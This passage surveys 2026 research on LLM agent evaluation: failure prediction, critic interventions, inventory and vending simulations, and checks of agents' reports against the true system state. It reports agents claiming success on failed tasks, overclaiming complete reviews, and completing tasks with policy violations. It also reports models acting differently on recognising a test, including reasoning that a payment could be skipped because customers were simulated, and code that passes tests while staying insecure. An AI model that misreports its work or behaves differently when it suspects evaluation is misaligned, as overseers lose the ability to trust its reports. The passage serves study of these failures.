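A predictor can score well without using any information from the run. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give an example in which an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A predictor could assign a risk of 0.1 to every run of the easy task and 0.9 to every run of the hard task. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed and a successful run, it would rank 81 correctly, tie on 18 and get one wrong, for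 an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task its AUROC would be 0.5, so it can't distinguish the attempts that are going wrong from the others.

The same thing happens on a large scale. In the main collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of the pairs compared different tasks or models. A score based only on past failure rates reached 0.945. Predictors that read the first few steps of a run reached only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task, although one rose to 0.65 after 20 turns. The researchers estimate that stopping bad runs early would be worthwhile only at about 0.84 to 0.93.

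Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found much the same with seven recent models on 500 real software issues. Issue difficulty alone gave an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors based on the agent's record reached about 0.62. Adding the record to issue difficulty and the model's identity did not measurably improve prediction. The two studies share an author and rely mainly on coding tasks, so they are not fully independent evidence.

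This matters because a restart helps only if the particular attempt was unlucky. Shi and Assunção consider a hypothetical case in which half the issues are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% rate. In 100 runs, a predictor based only on difficulty flags the 50 runs on hard issues, 45 of which fail. Restarting all 50 turns an average of 4.5 failures into successes and 4.5 successes into failures, so there is no net gain even though the predictor has an AUROC of 0.90.

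### When an interruption does more harm than good

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak et al., 2026) tested what happens when an agent receives a critic's warnings while it works. The critic was a small language model trained to predict after each step whether the run would fail, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. However, the test data came from only 21 tasks, so this score may partly reflect the critic recognising which tasks were hard.

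When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its prompt. It could intervene up to three times per run. The researchers tried each method with the critic's original probabilities and with adjusted ones, giving four variants. The table gives each agent's success rate without the critic and, in brackets, the change in percentage points under the best variant. HotPotQA questions require several facts, and GAIA contains tasks for a general assistant. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, these agents usually failed.

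| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% (−2.3) | 18.9% (−4.4) | 5.8% (+2.8) |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% (0.0) | 34.4% (−3.3) | 14.7% (+1.1) |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% (−25.5) | 46.7% (−30.0) | 16.1% (+0.5) |

The same critic lowered MiniMax's score on HotPotQA by about 26 points and left GLM's unchanged. The losses for MiniMax are far too large to be chance. The evidence for a gain is weaker, because the 2.8-point increase is the best of four variants and close to the smallest effect the test could detect.

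A short calculation shows when interruptions help. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that the interruptions rescue, and d the share of successes that they disrupt. The success rate then changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d,

which is positive only if

p > d / (r + d).

Suppose a critic rescues 20% of failures and disrupts 10% of successes. The break-even failure rate is then about 33%. For a weak agent that fails 60 of 100 tasks, the critic rescues 12 and disrupts 4. For a strong agent that fails only 10, the same critic rescues 2 and disrupts 9, because most of the tasks it can affect would have succeeded anyway.

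In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen failed 42 on its own. The critic rescued 7 of these (r = 17%) and disrupted 11 of the 58 successes (d = 19%), so Qwen answered four fewer questions correctly with the critic. Its 42% failure rate was below the break-even rate of 53%. In a trial of 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%, which gives a break-even rate of 82%. Qwen's failure rate there was 89%, so the formula correctly predicted a gain in the full test of 202 tasks. But the estimate of d probably rests on only about 16 successful runs, because Qwen rarely succeeded in the trial.

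Vasudev and colleagues sensibly recommend such a trial before turning on a critic, but some of their figures are inconsistent. An appendix lists 58 rescues and 13 disruptions for GLM across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would mean a clear gain, yet GLM's success rate did not rise on either benchmark. The success rates are therefore better evidence than the published values of r and d.

Most of the damage came from interrupting agents that were already right. In every disrupted HotPotQA run that the researchers analysed, the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps without interruption. For example, Qwen had the right year, 1974, but after three interruptions it searched at length and answered 2004. The share of MiniMax's HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

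When the critic interrupted made little difference. Qwen succeeded on 51% of questions with the critic, 49% with interruptions at random steps at the same rate, and 57% with no interruptions. Even a perfect critic that interrupted only failing runs would have raised success by just 4 to 8 percentage points. Running each task twice and keeping the better answer would have added 7 to 11 points, but this requires a way to tell which answer is better.

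### Paying for a stronger answer

A system can also respond to doubt by leaving the first model alone and buying a second answer from a better one. If the second answer costs c, measured as a fraction of the value of a correct answer, the break-even condition becomes

p > (c + d) / (r + d),

where p is now the probability that this particular answer is wrong. Suppose the better model corrects 60% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones, and c is 0.20. The second answer is then worth buying if the first has more than about a 35% chance of being wrong.

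*Belief-Guided Inference Control for Large Language Model Services via Verifiable Observations* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents VEROIC, a system that decides whether to accept a cheap answer or pay for a stronger model. VEROIC treats the cheap answer's reliability as the hidden state of a POMDP. It updates a belief about that state from four kinds of check, such as format rules and unit tests, and from two scores, one for agreement among repeated answers and one from a small verifier. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then makes the decision. One budget covers the whole series of requests, so the policy may accept a doubtful answer now to save money for a worse one later.

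The main test paired an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 70-billion-parameter one. The closest competing method used the same signals to predict the risk of each answer separately, and requested a second answer when the risk exceeded a fixed limit.

| Result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | VEROIC | Separate risk prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 92.4% | 91.2% |
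| AUROC for finding poor answers | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Recovery delay after a severe lapse in quality | 77 | 98 |

VEROIC led in correct answers on all seven datasets by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, or at most six questions in a series of 500. Yuan and colleagues describe drawing 500 different problems from each dataset, but HumanEval, one of the seven, has only 164. The questions came in random order, so the reliability of one answer should help little in predicting the reliability of the next. The tests could therefore hardly show whether carrying a belief from one request to another is useful.

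VEROIC has not been tested on agents that act. In its tests, a better answer replaced the first one. A purchasing agent would have to get the second opinion before sending the order, because a correct quantity that arrives afterwards doesn't cancel an order already sent.

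## Simulations: acting on consequences that arrive weeks later

An agent can receive a correct warning, or work out what has gone wrong, and still place the wrong order the next morning. To study this, researchers have to follow an agent's decisions for months and know what it could not see, which is easiest in a simulated business. The most detailed such simulation is SMB Bench, a produce-buying desk from *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*. Shardul Bansal, Seth Schilbe and Jarrod Barnes, who wrote the paper, work for Oro AI, which publishes the benchmark.

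### Ninety mornings at a produce wholesaler

The simulated wholesaler sells 18 to 20 kinds of produce to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers, called accounts. The model starts a fresh conversation at 5 a.m. every day, so its only memory of earlier days is what it wrote in a notebook. It can query a database of business records, read the suppliers' offers, order produce, update its notes and choose which accounts to protect against shortfalls. If a protected account's order is incomplete at 6 a.m., the simulator buys the missing produce at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

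Two effects of the model's decisions are hard to see. The first is lost demand, because sales records don't show what customers would have bought while a shelf was empty, as in the paper warehouse. Here the records do include the hours out of stock, which allows a rough correction. If 9,000 grams of potatoes sold on a day when the shelf was empty for 8 of 16 hours, demand was probably about 18,000 grams. The second effect develops over weeks, as an account that receives less than it ordered gradually orders less. Three weeks of 10% shortfalls cost the wholesaler about two-thirds of that account's business.

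A made-up account shows why this is difficult. Suppose it orders ten cases a day at $14 each, the wholesale price is $10, and the wholesaler is always one case short. Without protection, the wholesaler earns $35.30 a day, which is $36 on nine cases minus $0.70 in compensation (5% of the missing case's price). With protection, it buys the tenth case for $25.40 and earns only $24.60 a day. After three weeks, protection looks like a mistake because the wholesaler has earned about $517 and could have earned as much as $741 without it. But if the unprotected account then cuts its orders to a third, the wholesaler earns at most $13.33 a day from it. Over 90 days, the wholesaler earns $2,214 with protection and at most $1,661 without it.

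If the account never reacted to shortfalls, protection would waste $963. The model has no way to identify the kind of customer at the start, because each of the six simulated businesses exists in three versions that are byte-for-byte identical on day 0. Accounts don't react to shortfalls in normal quarters, but they do in customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters. In supplier-shock quarters, the cheapest supplier also becomes less reliable for orders placed from day 21 onward.

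The researchers chose these two changes because each cost an inattentive buyer at least 0.25% of revenue in at least four of the six businesses. They rejected four other candidates, including a fall in product quality. SMB Bench therefore contains more costly delayed effects than an ordinary sample of business problems would.

The simulator can also restore its exact state from any past morning. Researchers can then change one decision and see what difference it makes by the end of the quarter, which is impossible in a real business.

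Three programs without a language model provide standards for comparison:

- The fixed buying rule estimates demand from the last 14 days, corrects for stockouts, and orders enough to last until the next delivery plus a day and a half. It protects accounts only when the local price is close to the contract price, and it never changes its method.
- The scripted expert follows the practices of experienced wholesalers. It protects every account from day 0 and combines orders to save on delivery fees.
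- The perfect-foresight solver knows the future and makes a new plan every day.

### Profits with and without delayed effects

Sixteen models each attempted the 18 tasks three times, which gave 859 valid runs. Only three models earned more on average than the fixed rule. The table gives the average profit per quarter for these three and some of the others.

| Buyer | All quarters | Normal quarters | Quarters with reacting customers |
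|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $5,404 | $10,331 | $2,941 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

Almost all of Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the rule came from normal quarters. When customers reacted to shortfalls, it earned only $48 more than the rule, so only two of the 16 models clearly beat the rule in the conditions the benchmark was built to test. DeepSeek's model made a profit in normal quarters but lost money heavily in the others, a difference of about $16,000. An evaluation with only normal quarters would not have shown this weakness.

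No model matched the scripted expert's average of $10,795, and the solver earned $16,923. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the expert's programmers already knew that protecting customers is profitable in most of these quarters. The fixed rule had less of an advantage, although it included a correction for stockouts that the models had to work out on their own.

A similar result comes from *AutoVend* (2026), a simulation in which one agent stocks 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse. Four of the five LLM agents tested did worse than a rule-based inventory program.

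### From a written diagnosis to a changed order

Bansal and colleagues examined 485 runs by nine of the models in more detail. In 136 cases, a model forecast a product's demand numerically in its notes, and in 107 of them (79%) it then stocked less than 60% of that forecast. GPT-6 Astra, the model with the highest average profit, noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven straight days and planned a modest increase. It still ordered too little, and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

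Written forecasts were rare (fewer than one for every three runs), so these cases may not be typical. Holding less than the forecast might also be sensible for produce that spoils, though the replays give some evidence against this. The researchers found 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote, after a week with many empty shelves, that it should restock. The models raised their orders in only eight of these cases. When the researchers returned the simulation to those mornings and placed orders that followed the notes, the value of the business at the end of the quarter rose by an amount equal to 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

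The models responded even less often to the loss of customers. The nine models completed 323 quarters in which accounts reacted to shortfalls. In 69 of these, the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own earlier shortfalls, but it also protected all six accounts within three days in only 12 of those 69. Grok 4.7 identified this cause in 26 quarters and never protected the accounts in time. On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed falling orders to outside demand, and it did not turn on protection until day 71.

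Counting 12 out of 323 makes the models look worse than they were, because a model that protected every account at the start would be included in the 323 but would usually have no lost orders to explain. The share of written diagnoses that led to prompt action is more informative, and it is still low at 12 out of 69 (17%).

Notes are also an imperfect record of what a model recognised. Gemini 4 Argon often tried to save its whole notebook at once, which exceeded the size limit, and in 15 of its 54 runs it went at least 40 days without saving anything. The researchers also searched the models' reasoning, but most companies release only summaries of it. In 91 decisions where the notebooks of Astra and Sol gave a reason for holding back an order, that reason never appeared in the summaries. DeepSeek's full reasoning was available, and it contained the reason in 43 of 45 cases. Some models may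 therefore have recognised the loss of customers even though neither their notes nor their reasoning summaries show it.

### What the normal quarters reveal

Claude Fable 5.1 protected more of its accounts' product lines as the quarter went on, but probably not because of the delayed drop in orders. In the customer-loss quarters, where customers reacted by ordering less, it protected 23% of the lines on day 14 and 37% on day 88. In the normal quarters, where customers didn't react, protection rose even more, from 13% to 39%.

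Bansal and colleagues made this comparison for 15 models. No model's increase was reliably larger in customer-loss quarters, as none of the 95% intervals lay entirely above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 had the largest average difference. Its protection rose 20 points more when customers reacted, but with only 18 runs in each condition, the interval ran from −4 to +44. The test can't detect learning in models that started with full protection, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, because their protection couldn't increase.

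A few individual runs do show an agent learning from a delayed effect. In one, Gemini 4 Argon protected two accounts on day 2 and left four unprotected. On day 10 it compared them and found that the unprotected four had cut their orders by about half, while the protected two had not changed theirs. It protected the four that same morning. The comparison was in effect a small controlled experiment, and it gave the model a reason to attribute the drop to its own shortfalls rather than to a general fall in demand.

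Grok 4.7 had no such comparison. In both versions of the same business, it concluded that shortfalls don't reduce future orders. This was true in the normal quarter, but in the customer-loss quarter, orders from the unprotected accounts fell to between 11% and 20% of their usual level. On the last day, the notes still listed the customers' sensitivity as unverified.

### Acting too little and acting too much

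*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) separately measures whether an agent understands its situation and whether it then chooses well, which a profit figure alone doesn't show. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. It can't directly see six conditions, including the state of the port, the health of a supplier and the level of demand. Each condition produces a weekly symptom, such as how long ships wait for a berth, and the agent must write down its reasons before every order.

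The upper standard is a program that receives the same observations as the agent. It keeps an exact belief state for each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action. The lower standard is a simple stocking rule that ignores all the symptoms. An agent's skill score is

(cost of the simple rule − cost of the agent) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the belief-state program).

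On one of the 50 test cases, the simple rule cost $9,101, the belief-state program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so the model's score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. A score below zero means the agent would have saved money by ignoring the symptoms.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Skill score | Diagnosed weeks with a stockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
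| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models identified most of the problems, usually in the week they began, yet two of them did worse than a rule that didn't use the symptoms at all. The models with negative scores ran out of stock no more often than GPT-5.4, so stockouts don't explain the difference. They seem to have overspent on guarding against shortages. DeepSeek, for example, correctly identified a two-week canal closure, but it locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more by sea, although it was selling about 20 a week and had 117 on the way.

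Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake when the port was congested. It had no stock left but 104 units in transit, and it ordered nothing because more units would add to an oversized pipeline. Counting orders in transit keeps the predictor in the paper warehouse from overcorrecting. But here the units were stuck behind congestion that the model itself had diagnosed, so it misjudged when they would arrive. It ended with four weeks of empty shelves.

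Deb and Krishnan warn against treating a stockout in a diagnosed week as a failure to act. All four models ran out of stock more often in stressed weeks they diagnosed than in those they missed, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause stockouts. The order that caused a shortage may also have been placed weeks earlier. The skill score avoids these difficulties, but it is based on one run per model and case. The belief-state program also had the exact probabilities of every hidden change, while the models received only a verbal description.

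The models in STOCKTAKE named over 80% of the hidden problems, whereas the models in SMB Bench explained their lost orders in only 21% of the relevant quarters. The two figures measure different things, but the tasks also differ in difficulty. STOCKTAKE's prompt lists the possible problems, each has its own symptom on the screen, and none depends on what the agent does. In SMB Bench, the model has to suspect that its own deliveries weeks ago caused today's small orders. Current models appear to find this kind of credit assignment much harder than matching visible symptoms to a list of possible problems.

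### Training a model to keep its commitments

Bansal and colleagues also tried to train a smaller open model to act on delayed effects. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B on 65,235 tool calls from the most profitable runs of stronger models. It became better at predicting the next call but much worse at the job. It took over 24 quarters from day 60 and broke down in 17 of them, mostly because of badly formed commands. It never earned more than the original model. Imitation may have failed because the training records lacked the reasoning behind the calls.

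For the main experiment they used Qwen3.8-27B and the replay function. They restored a morning between day 60 and day 85 from a stronger model's run and let Qwen finish the quarter four times. An attempt counted as a success if it earned more than the stronger model had from the same morning. If R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and R̄ is the average over the four attempts, training weighted each attempt by

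(R − R̄) / R̄.

If one of the four attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of +3 and each of the others gets −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, the model learns nothing from that morning.

Using dollars as the reward worked badly because an attempt that crashed counted as a loss of $65,000. Suppose one attempt crashes and three finish with a loss of $20,000 each. The average loss is then $31,250, so training rewards all three that finished, even if the stronger model had made a profit. With the dollar reward, the share of attempts that finished fell from 100% to 69% after four rounds of training, compared with 94% when the reward counted successes.

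The final test used a sixth business that was not used in training. The trained and untrained versions of Qwen each ran it for 12 quarters with identical instructions.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that recognised the effect of stockouts | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Times protection was switched off, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
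| Average profit, normal quarters | −$4,748 | −$3,557 |
| Average profit, customer-loss quarters | −$2,641 | −$1,578 |
| Average profit, supplier-shock quarters | −$10,564 | −$8,352 |

Training barely changed how often the model detected hidden demand, but it made the model's actions much steadier. The untrained model's worst quarter shows why steadiness can matter. After a single normal onion order following a shortfall, it decided that protection wasn't worth the money and issued 31 commands over two days to switch it off. The quarter ended with a loss of $13,913.

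The effect on profit is uncertain. The trained model lost $1,489 less per quarter on average, with a standard error of $1,133, so the true difference could easily be zero. Severe losses fell from 25% to 8%, but that is a fall from three of 12 quarters to one of 12. If training had no effect, chance alone would put at least three of the four severe losses in the untrained group about 30% of the time. The researchers used the fifth business to choose between versions, and their selection rule had favoured the untrained model there.

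The instructions also gave both versions much of the answer by stating that the best buyers protect every account from the first morning and seldom switch the protection off. The experiment therefore measures how consistently a model follows good advice over 90 days, and doesn't show that it learned to discover a delayed effect. Better instructions seem to have mattered more than training. With better instructions and no training, the average result on the fifth business rose from a loss of $8,599 to a profit of $1,216, although part of this rise came from fewer crashes.

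Keeping the commitment created a new expense, emergency purchases at the local market. The trained model spent $11,868 a quarter on them, while GPT-6 Astra spent $4,190 running the same business. About 90% of the trained model's emergency spending went on produce that a wholesaler had offered in time and on affordable credit. The model held less than a day's stock although deliveries took 1.3 days on average, possibly because its instructions were to keep stocks of quickly discounted goods low. It ran short of cash in five of the 12 quarters, and the protection it had promised its customers failed. Protecting customers was probably right, but it could be profitable only if the model also ordered enough from wholesalers beforehand.

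### Waiting for a known reward

Much simpler tests examine only whether a model will wait. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could eat, for one point, or wait, and waiting to the end earned two points. It waited to the end in 76% of 19,200 runs. In about half of the other runs, it ate at the first step.

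Requiring the model to ask itself questions before each choice slightly reduced how often it waited to the end, from 78% of runs when the questions were optional to 74%. The assigned character had a far larger effect. Models told to act as children or to crave sweets gave in much more often, while almost all models with no assigned age or craving waited. The result may therefore reflect role-play more than patience.

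The test also doesn't require the model to discover the delayed effects of its earlier choices, which is what makes SMB Bench difficult. The model learns the size and date of the reward in advance. A model that waits whenever it should could still never connect a customer's small order with a delivery from last month.

### Vending machines and models that suspect a test

The best-known simulation of this kind, the older *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. In its worst run, however, the model sold nothing.

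Many failures began when a model misunderstood a delivery date. A supplier's email gave an expected date, and on the morning of that date the model assumed that the goods had arrived, although they might come later in the day. It then tried to stock the machine and got an error. Checking again that evening would have solved the problem, but the models usually looked for another explanation and rarely recovered. One closed its business and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found little connection between when a model's memory filled up and when its sales stopped, so a lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

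Newer models do much better on a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*. It adds failed deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds, and runs for a full simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. On the leaderboard on Andon Labs' own *Vending-Bench 2* page, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol came close with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times as much as Astra. In *MerchantBench*, the simulated online shop, the best LLM agent reached only 27% of the average final assets of human participants.

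A poor final balance doesn't show whether an agent missed a problem or noticed it and failed to act, and the balance can also depend on whether the model believes its customers are real. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 came third in SMB Bench but only 12th in Vending-Bench 2. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were exam questions, and it placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, reproduced by AI Engineer (2026), shows an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of a simulation.

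SMB Bench's customers are simulated too, and all six businesses belong to one industry. The researchers based shoppers' demand on public retail data and consulted wholesalers about the workflow, but a programmed rule determines how quickly an account cuts its orders. A real restaurant that received nine cases instead of ten would often telephone the same morning. The agent would have its verification signal within hours, or might lose the customer at once. Other researchers can check the counts of notes and orders because Oro AI has published its data, but they would need records from real wholesalers to learn how real customers react.

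## Agent records checked against the true state of the system

A customer who reads "your refund has been processed" can't see whether the shop's database contains a refund, and the agent that wrote the message may not have checked. If the refund is missing, the message is a false success, a report that a failed task was completed. False successes are hard to notice because they read just like true reports of success. To count them, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from the agent, so they use test environments whose databases they can read after the agent finishes.

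### Where the true state comes from

In tau2-bench, an agent serves customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and a second language model plays the customer. After each conversation, a program checks whether the final state of the system matches the state the task requires. In AppWorld, agents write code that calls simulated apps for payments, shopping, music and email, and tests check what changed in the databases.

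Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe such a check in Thinkingbox, their collection of 507 business tasks. Before every attempt, a program resets the database and gives the agent a separate copy, so that one attempt can't affect another. Afterwards, the program extracts the agent's changes, and the attempt passes only if they include every required change and no forbidden ones. An agent that refunds the right order but also alters another customer's record therefore fails.

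### Failed tasks reported as completed

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight families of models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Of these runs, 1,730 had failed. A program searched the agent's last message in each failed run for claims of success, such as "successfully" or "all set", and for admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. A message with only claims counted as a false success, one with only admissions as an honest failure, and one with both or neither as ambiguous.

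| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In a sample of 200 failed runs that excluded ambiguous ones, human labels agreed with the program's 91.5% of the time. However, a message can be labeled a false success even when the agent did what it claimed. For example, if an agent cancels an order it should have left alone and truthfully reports the cancellation, the task has failed and the message counts as a false success. The rates therefore measure how often failed runs end with a report of success, not how often agents invent actions.

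An owner who relies on these messages needs to know what share of completion claims are false. If every successful run ended with such a claim, 616 of about 8,760 claims were false, or 7%. Counting the ambiguous messages as claims raises the share to 11%. Since 17.5% of all runs failed, runs that claimed completion failed roughly half as often as runs overall. A completion claim is therefore more informative than the ordering tool's success message in the paper example, but it is still far from proof of success.

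False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often generated arguments that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Advani could label AppWorld runs without interpreting any wording, because the agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", so Advani excluded them. Of the 1,879 failed runs by the other two that ended with an explicit status, 75.8% had the status "success". Another 1,042 runs stopped without any status, and if all of those count as failures, the share of failed runs marked "success" falls to 49%. The published counts also imply that when these agents reported success, they were wrong 71% of the time (1,425 of 2,014 runs). The agents used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which were old by 2026, so these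 rates may not apply to current agents.

### The telecom exception

Only 15 of the telecom failures were false successes. In this domain, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, for example whether a phone works again after a repair. When a repair fails, the customer can tell the agent right away that there is still no signal, which could explain the low rate.

The comparison doesn't prove this, because telecom is the only domain where the customer can check, and it also differs in other ways. Its tasks involve troubleshooting devices, and 11% of its runs failed, compared with 22% in the other two domains. Failed troubleshooting may also end more often with a transfer to a human, which the phrase search counts as an admission. A direct test would run the same tasks twice, with and without the customer's ability to check.

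### False claims by newer agents

Li and colleagues had 18 models attempt every Thinkingbox task 20 times. Many of the failed attempts ended normally after valid tool calls that changed the database. A monitor that checks only for crashes or failed calls would miss these failures, although an agent can end normally without claiming success.

Among agents that control robots, the share of failed episodes that end with a claim of completion varies greatly with the setting. In *RUIBench* (2026), it was 82.1% for Claude Code and 70.9% for Codex. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), it was between 15.0% and 34.2% for three configurations, each with only 20 to 41 failed attempts.

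Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' reports with logs of their actions. They asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to fit in each model's context window. Even though a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line unique to it, 68% of the 1,140 runs missed at least one file. In 80% of these incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs and mentioned the gap in the rest. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in 10% of its incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 66%.

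Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Each agent's own record already contained evidence that its review was incomplete, so partial observability can't explain the false claims.

### Why LLM judges missed false successes

A company could have a second model read each transcript and decide whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five judge models with several prompts on about 200 tau2-bench runs, roughly half of them false successes and the rest real ones. The best combination reached an AUROC of only 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the agent's last message removed from the transcript. The same judge scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions, so a lack of information wasn't the main problem. The judges seem to have relied on tone.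 On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than runs with an admission of failure, whatever the true outcome.

The best judge on AppWorld scored 0.54, but this score is weak evidence about whether judges notice failure. The test compared false successes with honest failures, and the task had failed in both. A perfect judge would have rated every run as failed and scored 0.5.

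Simple classifiers that count words and word pairs did better. On tau2-bench tasks outside their training data, they told false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, and took about a millisecond per run. But they depend heavily on vocabulary. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, averaged 0.69. With 100 labelled examples of each type from the new domain, it reached 0.83. The AppWorld classifier scored 0.95, but it separated false successes from honest failures, which only requires reading the status field.

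Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison favors the classifier, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of its test runs and 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, a method that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on this mix, so the classifier's lead on AUROC is better evidence that it outperforms the judge.

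All five judges date from 2025 or earlier. In the more recent *RUIBench*, a fresh judge saw only the final images that the robot's agent had already received, and it recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had made most of these claims without taking another look, so they often had the evidence and didn't use it. However, these percentages mean little without the share of true claims that the judge rejects, because a judge that rejected every claim would catch all the false ones.

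Images are also better suited to checking a task such as moving an object than to checking a change in a database. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists the errors of judges that look at phone screens. Some accepted a screen that only resembled the goal, and some rejected a real success because the changed setting was not visible.

### The right result by the wrong procedure

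An agent can also leave the database in the correct state while breaking the rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. A GPT-5 judge received the company's policy, the correct solution and the full transcript, and checked six requirements. For example, the agent had to follow the policy, describe it correctly, report prices as the database gave them, and carry out every action it claimed. A single violation disqualified a success.

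| Agent | Retail successes | Without violations | Airline successes | Without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved a violation. Mistral completed more retail tasks than Kimi, but fewer without a violation. These violations vary in severity, but a misdescribed refund rule counts as much as an unauthorised refund.

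Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 95% of the flags. This check didn't measure how many violations the judge missed, so it doesn't contradict the weak AUROC scores of Advani's judges. It also revealed faults in the benchmark. In a few runs, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act and the run passed by accident. Some tasks penalised legitimate alternative solutions. If tau2-bench does the same, some of its recorded failures were acceptable solutions.

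### Code that passes its tests but remains unsafe

In software, the usual check on the final state is a set of tests, which can miss security holes. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave 150 security tasks to seven agent systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 valid execution traces. They found 252 cases in which the code ran and passed the available tests but triggered a security scanner or a scoring rule for risky patterns. Manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent security failures. In 39 of the 170, the agent had attempted a relevant defence but left it incomplete.

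In one task, a program built a system command from user-supplied text, which would let an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless text, so they passed. The repair lacked a necessary protection in 48% of the confirmed cases and introduced a new weakness in another 31%.

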